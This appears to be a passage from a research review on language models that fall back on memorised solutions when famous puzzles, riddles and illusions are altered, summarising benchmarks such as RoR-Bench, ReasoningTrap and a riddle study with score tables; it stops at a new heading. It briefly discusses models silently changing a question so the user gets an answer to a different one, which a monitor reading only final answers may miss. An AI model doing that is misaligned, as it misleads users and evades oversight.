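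The collection also contains a close match for the extinction problem. In the usual bridge-and-torch puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross must share one torch on a bridge that holds two. They can all cross in 17 minutes if the two slowest go together. In the altered puzzle, the second person needs 3 minutes and the bridge holds all four. The old schedule now takes 20 minutes, which exceeds the 17-minute limit, while crossing all together takes 10.

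The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse when scoring. A grader who checks only whether the plan works would pass the seven crossings with the goat. Malek and colleagues limited the re-dressed comparison to questions with a definite answer, such as the minimum number of crossings, so a long but workable plan counts there as an error.

### Warnings and impossible problems

A model might give the old answer because it treats the edit as a typing error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. In each pair, a small change makes the usual method useless. For example, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered problem, they drive away from each other and never meet.

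The researchers ran every problem five times, with GPT-4o marking the answers. They then repeated the test with a warning that the problems were correct as written and that the model should follow their literal meaning. For the 32 altered text problems that have no solution, they also tried adding a worked example of another unsolvable problem to the warning.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Altered, with warning | Unsolvable | Unsolvable, with warning and example |
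|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% | 14% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% | 13% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% | 11% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 25% | 31% | 6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% | 3% | 11% |

o1 had the best score on the altered problems, and it was only 30%. Across all the models, the average shortfall on altered problems was 52 points, and the warning reduced it to 47. If models had mostly been correcting supposed typing errors, an instruction to stop should have helped much more. It is possible that they read the instruction and went on correcting anyway, so the result doesn't rule repair out, but it does make it less likely as the main cause.

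The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82% to 44%. Models became pedantic when told to read literally. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

Showing models the original problem and its solution first raised scores on the altered version by an average of 5 points among nine leading models, and by 12.5 points when combined with the warning. o1 reached 49% that way. Luchins's students, by contrast, got stuck on the old method after practicing it. Seeing both versions may help models notice the difference between them. Five examples of other altered problems, with their answers, raised scores by about 10 points.

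The unsolvable problems include finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance and naming the direction in which smoke blows from an electric locomotive. The models produced solutions where there were none, whereas Luchins's participants gave up on the solvable extinction problem. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% with a warning and one example, so it could often recognise an unsolvable problem once told that "no solution" was acceptable. The models seem to have a general habit of assuming that every question has an answer. This would affect new puzzles too, so it shouldn't count as template capture.

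RoR-Bench is also limited as evidence because it lacks a re-dressed control. The altered problems had to require a different method from the originals, but they didn't have to be easier, so part of the drop may be due to difficulty. Models that did well on the originals also tended to do well on the altered problems (a correlation of 0.72), as one would expect if general ability played a part.

Results from a smaller set of 57 image pairs, many based on optical illusions, point more clearly to recognition as the cause of the errors. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o scored between 87% and 91% on the originals and between 15% and 19% on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on the originals (58%) but higher on the altered versions (34%). The researchers read the answers and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the famous illusion behind an image, which helps when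 the image is standard but hurts when it has been changed.

### How sound are the altered puzzles?

For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand. They report that leading models came close to a perfect score on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

One clear failure involves a well-known riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. When a variant changed three years to three days, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still chose the lions. They explained that the animals would be dead or too weak to attack, which is wrong because lions can easily survive three days without food.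 The variant's expected answer is the room of fires, because they are supposedly in a fireplace, but the puzzle describes them as raging. A model could therefore reject the lions for good reasons and still be marked wrong.

Another variant concerns three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along an edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of eight cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero. Models from all three companies answered 3/4. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is the clearest case of deliberate repair in any of these studies, and it is arguably reasonable, because nobody can choose at random from a single option.

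The human graders marked answers wrong if they were only partly correct or if the graders were unsure. Together with the doubtful answer key, this means the scores probably understate what the models could do. cpldcpu's collection has similar flaws. In one puzzle labelled "easy", two islanders each call the other a liar, and the solver must say which of them tells the truth. Either could be the honest one, so the puzzle has no answer.

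Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, with instructions to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, check the answer against the question, and say so if information was missing. Five open models gained 5 to 10 percentage points. As with RoR-Bench, the instructions helped, but most of the errors remained.

### Brute force in place of insight

Models also choose long methods for puzzles that have no famous solution. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected the 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers that users of the puzzle website Braingle had rated hardest. They examined whether a model finds the neat idea that shortens a problem or works through the possibilities one by one, and used OpenAI's o3 to classify the solutions.

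One puzzle asks for a six-digit number. A long clue describes six numbers made by shifting or swapping its digits, and says that the first and last digits of their sum match the last two digits of the unknown number, in some order. The six numbers are all the rotations of the unknown number, so each digit appears once in every position and the sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23, and 23 × 111,111 = 2,555,553, which begins with 2 and ends with 3. The human solution starts from this shortcut and quickly narrows the options to a few candidates. o3 left the clue until last, then wrote out all six numbers and added them.

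Every model used brute force on some problems where the human solution did not, which resembles mental set on a critical problem. Brute force was less common in larger and more capable models, and in models that received a hint or an instruction to reason rigorously. But Han and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the human solutions, and found that brute force was more common on problems where the summary was poor. In those cases the model may never have had the insight available. The chess experts, by contrast, did know the shorter mate, as the control position showed. Without that kind of check, brute force is weak evidence for a set, because it may just be what a solver does when a problem is too hard.

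### Scores for current models

These measurements are dated, as none includes a model released after the spring of 2025. In January 2025, cpldcpu noted that scores on the collection had been rising steadily, especially since o1, and many of the collection's remarks about what "all" models get wrong are older than that. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on any of these sets. A high score would be hard to interpret, because the altered puzzles have been public for a year or more and may now be in the training data.

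*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026) is the closest recent measurement, and it tests elementary tasks in general. It tried 544 new prompts on 18 models. The prompts came in groups of four related variants, and each group was based on a prompt that at least one of five models had failed that spring. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every variant right on every repeated run. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. These results make it unlikely that the best current models would fail trivial puzzles at close to the 2025 rates, and they suggest that the remaining failures are inconsistent from one attempt to the next. But the prompts are not edits of famous puzzles, so they don't measure template capture.

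A second paper from the same month, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), tested whether models favour a puzzle's original solution and found no sign that they do. It took public logic puzzles, each with a single solution, and removed some clues so that other solutions became valid too. When two open-weight models (ones anyone can download) settled on the same solution, it was the original one in 32% to 37% of cases. If both had picked at random, the figure would have been 42%. But nobody knows whether these models had seen the puzzles in training, and logic puzzles from a public test set are far less famous than the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle.

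## Reasoning models that override a stated condition

A model can also restate a changed condition correctly and then ignore it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning rigidity in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. To study it, they built ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered competition-mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. They report that reasoning models show this rigidity more than models without reasoning training.

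One of the puzzles alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, a pair of young rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs grows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal reading, rejected it as "trivial", concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and returned to the Fibonacci numbers.

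Another altered puzzle includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic task of moving a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and used the Tower of Hanoi method anyway. In a mathematics problem where z was given as a positive real number, reasoning models kept treating it as a complex number.

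### Faults in the answer key

The mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and from the hardest level of a test set called MATH500. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to add "completely unusual conditions", wrote five variants of each of 220 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini then filtered the 1,100 variants, and a person with mathematical training checked those that remained. This left 34 AIME items and 50 from MATH500.

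Three of the six mathematics examples printed in the paper still have faulty answers. One asks for every x other than 1 that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right. Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, requires the first six to be consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36. But (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84, which is smaller. The third asks for a least value that does not exist, because one of the numbers can come as close to 1 as you like but cannot equal it.

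A careful solver could lose marks on all three. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reused the collection in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, but dropped items that were ambiguous, badly defined or nearly identical to others, keeping 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. The puzzles are variations on only ten basic ideas, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated puzzles would.

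### The contamination ratio

Jang and colleagues measure how far a model's reasoning drifts towards the old solution by splitting the reasoning into paragraphs and comparing each one with the solutions to the original and altered problems. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how alike the texts are. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are more similar to the solution to the original problem than to the solution to the altered problem.

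Suppose a model writes five paragraphs about the infertile rabbits, with these invented similarities:

| Paragraph | Similarity to original solution | Similarity to correct solution | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates that the pair is permanently infertile | 0.52 | 0.71 | correct |
| Wonders whether "permanently" was intended | 0.60 | 0.58 | original |
| Sets up the Fibonacci rule | 0.81 | 0.40 | original |
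| Calculates the numbers | 0.78 | 0.35 | original |
| Says that one pair would be too easy an answer | 0.50 | 0.69 | correct |

Three of the five are closer to the original, so the ratio is 3/5, or 60%.

The main weakness of the measure is that text similarity shows what a paragraph is about, not which method the model is using. The last paragraph rejects the correct answer but counts as uncontaminated because it uses similar words. A paragraph that mentions Fibonacci only to rule him out could also count as contaminated. The ratio also ignores the size of the difference, so the second paragraph counts as much as the third.

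Jang and colleagues found that contamination made little difference to accuracy until it reached about 40% of the paragraphs, after which accuracy fell sharply. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the share of contaminated paragraphs also rose from one stage of their reasoning to the next. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

This fits the idea that a model gets drawn further into the old solution as it goes on. But a wrong answer reached by the old method will end with paragraphs about that method, so a high ratio may only be another way of describing the error. The 40% threshold is also approximate and might change with a different embedding model. We also don't know what ratio a model would produce if it had never seen the original, and ordinary mathematical prose may resemble one reference text more than the other.

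### Accuracy given understanding

The second measure tries to separate models that misunderstand the condition from those that understand it and then abandon it. GPT-4o-mini reads the first 15 paragraphs of the tested model's reasoning and judges whether that model has understood the condition. The researchers then calculate accuracy over only the attempts that pass. If 12 of 16 attempts pass and 6 of those 12 are correct, accuracy given understanding is 50%.

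The judge's instruction is looser than this description suggests. The judge should approve the working if any part resembles any step of the correct solution, which does not establish that the model understood the condition. Fifteen paragraphs may also cover a base model's whole answer, including the result, but only the opening of a reasoning model's much longer one. The judge may therefore pass a base model's correct answers more readily than its wrong ones, which would raise the base model's score.

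Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge detects understanding. On the puzzles, o4-mini was right 29.5% of the time. The judge passed 39.8% of its attempts, and 56.4% of those were right, which accounts for only about 22 of the 29.5 points. About a quarter of its correct answers therefore came from attempts in which the judge decided it had not understood the condition. OpenAI hides this model's full reasoning, so the judge may have had little to read. The small model Satori-7B got only 4.9% of the altered AIME attempts right, but its accuracy given understanding was 53.3%, because that measure counts only the 5.7% of attempts that the judge passed.

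### Reasoning models and their base models

Jang and colleagues paired reasoning models with versions that lack long reasoning, and asked all of them to work step by step. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the model without long reasoning first, then the figure for the model with it. A single name means the same model ran with its thinking mode off and then on.

| Models | AIME, given understanding | AIME, all attempts | Puzzles, given understanding | Puzzles, all attempts |
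|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 59.1% / 49.2% | 45.8% / 42.5% | 40.9% / 39.1% | 30.2% / 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% / 33.3% | 43.4% / 29.6% | 74.3% / 38.3% | 67.7% / 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% / 24.1% | 42.7% / 20.8% | 74.2% / 38.5% | 64.5% / 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7% / 49.1% | 45.6% / 39.7% | 66.2% / 51.7% | 54.0% / 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% / 50.5% | 52.2% / 46.1% | 70.1% / 69.4% | 65.9% / 65.6% |
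| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% / 57.0% | 50.7% / 46.7% | 80.0% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 52.8% |

The first pair is weak evidence. On the altered AIME items, counting only attempts judged to have understood the condition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.1% ± 7.8 and QwQ-32B scored 49.2% ± 6.8, so their error ranges overlap. Over all attempts the gap shrinks to about 3 points, and QwQ-32B did better on the puzzles. The judge found that QwQ-32B understood the condition in 98% of its puzzle attempts, against 73% for its base model. If the judge was right, long reasoning helped the model grasp the condition more often, a benefit that accuracy given understanding is designed to exclude.

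The two Qwen3 models provide much stronger evidence. Turning on thinking cut Qwen3-235B's accuracy over all attempts from 42.7% to 20.8% on the altered AIME items and from 64.5% to 38.0% on the puzzles. These figures compare the same model with and without thinking, and they don't depend on anyone judging whether it understood the problem. On the puzzles, thinking also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 20 points, but it made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Long reasoning seems to cause serious trouble for some models, but the effect varies from model to model.

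### Three patterns and three hints

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps producing new readings of a plain condition and may switch between them. In "input distrust", its reasoning raises the possibility of a typo, bad translation or other mistake in the question. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions. Partial instruction attention resembles a missed edit, and input distrust corresponds to the repair explanation. Interpretation overload can also turn into repair if the model adopts a reading that restores the famous problem.

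They then wrote three hints based on these patterns, telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions given. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME items rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. On the altered MATH500 items it rose from 31% to between 32% and 41%. Scores on the original problems changed by no more than 3 points in either direction. Even with the best hint, the model failed most of the altered items.

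### Could the model be correcting a mistake?

A model that answers the standard Fibonacci puzzle without mentioning the changed condition may be making a sensible guess at what the user meant. The instruction to write "completely unusual conditions" strengthens this objection because it produced questions that few people would seriously ask.

There is some support for the explanation that the models are repairing a supposed typing error, since they sometimes mention one in their working and the hints improved their results. But most of the failures on these items persisted even when the models were told that nothing was mistyped, as they did with the warnings in RoR-Bench. The Tower of Hanoi case is also hard to explain as repair, because a typing error might change a word but is very unlikely to produce a whole sentence ruling out one particular puzzle.

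A better test would put equally odd conditions into problems with no famous version. A model that generally repairs odd problems should correct those too, while a model under template capture should follow them as stated. It would also help to examine what the model changes, because sensible repair should make the smallest change that gives a reasonable question, whereas capture should lead back to the famous problem even when a smaller correction is available. A model that thinks it has found a mistake can also tell the user. If it repairs the problem silently, the user gets the answer to a different question, and a monitor that reads only the final answer may not notice.

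A model should correct a condition when it is impossible or contradicts another, and the context makes the intended meaning clear. If several meanings are plausible, the model should ask which is meant or give an answer for each. If the condition is merely unusual, it should answer the question as written and perhaps add that the famous version of the problem has a different answer. By this standard, "permanently infertile" needs no correction, but a model would be right to object to the faulty ReasoningTrap item, which needs correction because it asks for a minimum that doesn't exist.

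Models can also fail to object when they should. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27%, and in another 44% it recognised the problem but carried out the request anyway. The researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A model that both corrects sound conditions and works around impossible ones would not be reliably judging what the user needs, but no single study has tested the same models for both errors.

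### Does longer reasoning help or harm?

Jang and colleagues also varied how much a single model, Qwen3-32B, could think before answering. They cut off its reasoning after a set number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) and added a sentence telling it to answer at once. The figures below are accuracy over all attempts.

| Thinking limit (AIME / MATH500) | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
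|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| 6,000 / 4,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| 10,000 / 6,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| No limit | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |

With each increase in the token limit, accuracy rises on the original items and falls on the altered ones. With 2,000 tokens, the model solved more altered AIME items than originals, as one would expect if the added conditions made them easier. Without a limit, it solved fewer than half as many. The model correctly answered half the altered AIME items when it had fewer tokens, so inability can't explain most of the failures.

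The same study found the opposite trend in o4-mini. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on the altered MATH500 items from 26.5% to 38.5%. On the altered AIME items, accuracy rose from 19.1% at low effort to 25.0% at medium and then fell to 22.8% at high, but these differences were within the error ranges. The main comparison of models understates what o4-mini could do, because its figures there match those at low effort.

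Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from stopping early. On their cleaned set of mathematics problems, they stopped a model's reasoning when its internal activity changed abruptly and it was confident of the next token. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote about a third as much and its accuracy fell from 48% to 33%, while a small Qwen3 model stayed at 57%. They used smaller models than Qwen3-32B and a different stopping rule, so both results can be right. A model may also be most confident when it has settled on the wrong method.

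*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes as the researchers requested longer reasoning. In one question, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of containing two who share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. In their reasoning, the models often named the paradox and then tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra puzzle sentences made the paradox harder to recognise. This resembles the benefit of a re-dressed control, though the extra sentences made the question longer without making it clearer.

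Reasoning can reduce accuracy even when no familiar problem is involved. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested more than 20 models on following instructions and found that writing out a chain of thought can make them much less accurate. The models tested in ReasoningTrap may have overridden some conditions in the same way, without any influence from the original solution.

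Reasoning models' better scores on trivialised puzzles seem to point the other way, but the models that Malek and colleagues compared differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the ordinary version on the trivialised puzzles. It also did worse on the re-dressed ones, so the familiar wording can't explain all of the difference.

In the closest test from 2026, Ran, Ma and colleagues altered one condition in textbook problems about the atmosphere so that the usual method no longer applied (*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*). Among problems a model could solve in their original form, the weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered versions and the strongest failed 3%. Turning on reasoning lowered this failure rate for every model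 tested.

Ran and colleagues also worked out in advance which wrong number the old method would give. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations, including the strongest, returned exactly that number. Such a match is better evidence of template capture than a paragraph's resemblance to an old solution, because it shows that the old method produced the answer. The altered problems could still be harder than the originals, and the study had no re-dressed version to check this.

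Greater reasoning effort has had mixed effects on the newest models in other tasks, which gives no reason to expect a simple rule. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive visual puzzles, greater effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%, but it did not help every model. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, greater effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined a tendency closer to template capture, in which models default to protecting someone or something without properly weighing the results. More thinking weakened this tendency in several models, but not steadily or in all of them.

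The effect of longer reasoning probably depends on whether a model uses it to return to the condition and catch an error or to build further on a mistaken start. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found the first behaviour in tasks that ask for every valid timetable or every set of numbers with a given sum. Models with long reasoning found more of the solutions than models with short reasoning and were less overconfident that their lists were complete. The extra reasoning may have helped because these tasks have no famous answer to fall back on.

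Redirecting a model's reasoning may be more useful than shortening it. When Guan and colleagues added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short-reasoning model's first answer, the model found more correct solutions. Lee and colleagues inserted sentences that prompted a model to reconsider its direction when its internal activity suggested a sudden turn or a loop. This raised accuracy on the cleaned ReasoningTrap mathematics problems by 2 to 7 points in three small models, though the best of them still got about two in five problems wrong.

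## Riddles without a trick, given to people and models

The comparisons so far have been between models' failures on altered puzzles and people's failures on other tasks, such as water jars or chess problems. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave people and models the same questions. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, so that a plain reading gives the answer. They call each altered riddle a "riddle riddle".

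One of the originals asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. Friday is the name of his horse. In the trick-free version he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. This pair illustrates the idea, but in the pair that was tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday in the original and on Monday in the trick-free version. Another original asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and its trick-free version asks what has keys and can open locks (a locksmith, or anyone else who carries keys). The trick-free version of the starving lions riddle is sounder than the variant with the disputed fireplace. The lion has gone three days without food, but an empty room replaces the room of fire, so one door is clearly safe.

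Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Each response consisted of one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers report that extended reasoning was always off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the 5,400 answers, and a human marker agreed closely with it on a sample of 240. At Princeton University, 100 adults each answered six questions on paper, three of each type, with no time limit.

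The main results use permissive scoring, which accepts the intended answer and certain others that make logical sense. On the original cowboy riddle, a person could get credit for saying that the cowboy arrived at midnight on Sunday, stayed the night and left on Sunday morning. On the altered version, a model could get credit for saying that he came on a horse called Sunday and left on a Monday, which is needlessly elaborate but consistent. Permissive scoring raised people's results on the genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The models did much worse on the trick-free versions under either scoring method.

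### Opposite failures

| | Genuine riddles | Trick-free versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: answer relied on a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: answer relied on a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models used a trick in half of all their answers to questions that had none. Tricks also accounted for 90.8% of their wrong answers to these questions, but that figure is less informative because a literal reading leads almost straight to the right answer and leaves few other ways to fail. People's errors on the genuine riddles were more mixed. Of these, 57.6% were too literal, and in the rest, people tried a trick that didn't work. The two types of question also overlap, since the answer key classes the solutions to five of the 30 genuine riddles as literal, including one that asks what is full of holes and still holds water (a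 sponge).

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their strategy more flexibly than models do. The human results show that the trick-free questions are easy enough, much as Luchins's control group showed for the water jars. But they are weaker evidence about flexibility, because most of the participants had probably never met the riddles. Participants solved only half of the originals, and the researchers removed the eight answers in which someone already knew the riddle. A person who doesn't know that Friday is the horse has no remembered answer to set aside. The chess experts, by contrast, knew the smothered mate, and most of them missed the better solution. A fairer comparison would give the trick-free versions to people who know the originals by heart.

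### Differences between models

| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Trick-free versions correct | Trick used on trick-free versions (estimate) | Riddles recalled almost word for word (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 78% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 59% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68% | 9 |
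| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 64% | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 42% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36% | 3 |

Every model did worse on the trick-free versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63. General ability doesn't explain which models did well. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23 points lower than Opus on the genuine riddles but 23 points higher on the trick-free ones. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 on both.

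It is unclear why Gemini 3.1 Pro was so much more flexible. The researchers mention changing the reasoning setting only for Qwen3.5 and leaving the other models on their defaults. Google's Pro models normally reason by default, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done some hidden reasoning. But hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the same would apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got fewer than half of the trick-free questions right.

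### Riddles known by heart

The last column of the table comes from a test of memorisation. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% after a pilot, because the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess without knowing the riddle.

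The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real text. If ten words remain and a model writes ten, eight of which match in order, the score is 0.8. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as almost word for word. All nine models reached 0.8 on a riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but no model did on some of the other riddles.

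The researchers then found that when a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to answer the original correctly and less likely to answer the trick-free version correctly. For each increase of one standard deviation in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84) and 0.76 times as high on the trick-free version (0.64 to 0.90). If a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, its accuracy would be 59% on the original and 43% on the trick-free version after such an increase.

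These opposite effects are strong evidence of template capture because most rival explanations predict effects in the same direction. A more capable model should do better on both versions, and confusing wording should make both harder. A stored solution is right for only one version, so it should help with that version and hurt with the other. A lack of ability is also an unlikely cause because the trick-free questions are so simple. One only requires subtracting five eggs from six, so a re-dressed control isn't needed to show that GPT-5.4 can do it.

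The evidence is correlational, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in ways other than fame. For example, removing the trick from a famous riddle may tend to leave a stranger question. The analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and overall model ability, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A firmer test would be to train a model on newly invented riddles and see whether its answers to their trick-free versions got worse.

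Memorised riddles can't explain all the errors either. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 recalled very few riddles almost word for word, yet they missed half of the trick-free questions. They may have memorised the gist without the exact wording, and Qwen3.5 did produce close paraphrases of many riddles. Alternatively, the general style of a riddle may be enough to make a model answer as if there were a trick, even when it hasn't memorised a particular solution. Memorisation also doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recalled 13 riddles almost word for word, but Gemini answered two and a half times as many of the trick-free questions correctly.

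### Is it reasonable to expect a trick?

Almost every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so a model that looks for one could be making a sound statistical inference rather than failing to reason. Fascendini and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that their conclusion still holds whatever we call the behaviour, because the models do not check whether a problem's content calls for a trick.

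The objection explains why a model would start by suspecting a trick, but a sound inference would also use the rest of the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 out of 100 riddle-like texts contain a trick, so the initial odds are 19 to 1. A riddle with a trick nearly always has an apparent contradiction for the trick to resolve, and a cowboy who stays from Friday to Monday presents none. If one in a thousand riddles with a trick lacks a contradiction, and all trick-free texts lack one, the odds become 19 to 1,000, or about a 2% chance of a trick. If trick-free riddles were rare enough in the training data, the odds would still favour a trick.

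Even a solver who is certain the questioner had a trick in mind needs an answer that fits the question. In many of the pairs, the old answer contradicts the new text. For example, a piano can't open locks, and an echo has no mouth. The permissive answer key credited some trick answers that did fit, but judging from the averages, about nine in ten trick answers to trick-free questions were still wrong. A model might answer as if the questioner had misquoted the riddle, as with the suspected typing errors in ReasoningTrap, but then its answer should mention the mismatch.

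The researchers' reply overstates the opposite view. If models ignored content, they would use tricks equally often in both conditions. But the share fell from 83% to 50% on average, and almost to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these models seem to give the changed words some weight, but often too little.

Good inference can also produce errors. In a comparative illusion, people accept a sentence such as "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to work out what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) partly explains differences in the strength of this illusion by supposing that readers weigh what a speaker is likely to mean against the chance that the words came out garbled. This is a sensible way to interpret what people say, but it still lets readers accept a sentence that makes no sense.

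### Illusions in ordinary pictures

The riddle study borrows its design from an experiment with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew a version in which one line is much longer than the other. Ullman made similar counterparts for ten well-known illusions and showed them to eight models that accept images. For example, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions, but also labelled most of the ordinary pictures as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they labelled all or nearly all of the ordinary pictures that way.

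That second result may arise partly because the models accepted a false statement from the questioner, but the first is harder to excuse. However, the same three models also reported illusions in some simple control pictures that Ullman had not designed to look like any illusion. As with the riddles, then, recognizing one famous example may be only part of the cause, and asking which of two blocks is brighter may be enough to suggest a trick. Ullman did not test people, reasoning that the correct answers are obvious to them.

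Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* that later models also give the stock answer when an illusion is reversed, though apparently for different reasons. The results suggested that memory overrode the picture in GPT-5 and competed with perception in Claude Opus 4.1, while Qwen models seemed to have trouble with the visual processing itself. More recent results are better. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model picked the larger side in at least 99% of attempts on control images with a real size difference of 10%. A Claude Haiku model did so in 77% of attempts without thinking and 100% with it.

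### The Moses illusion

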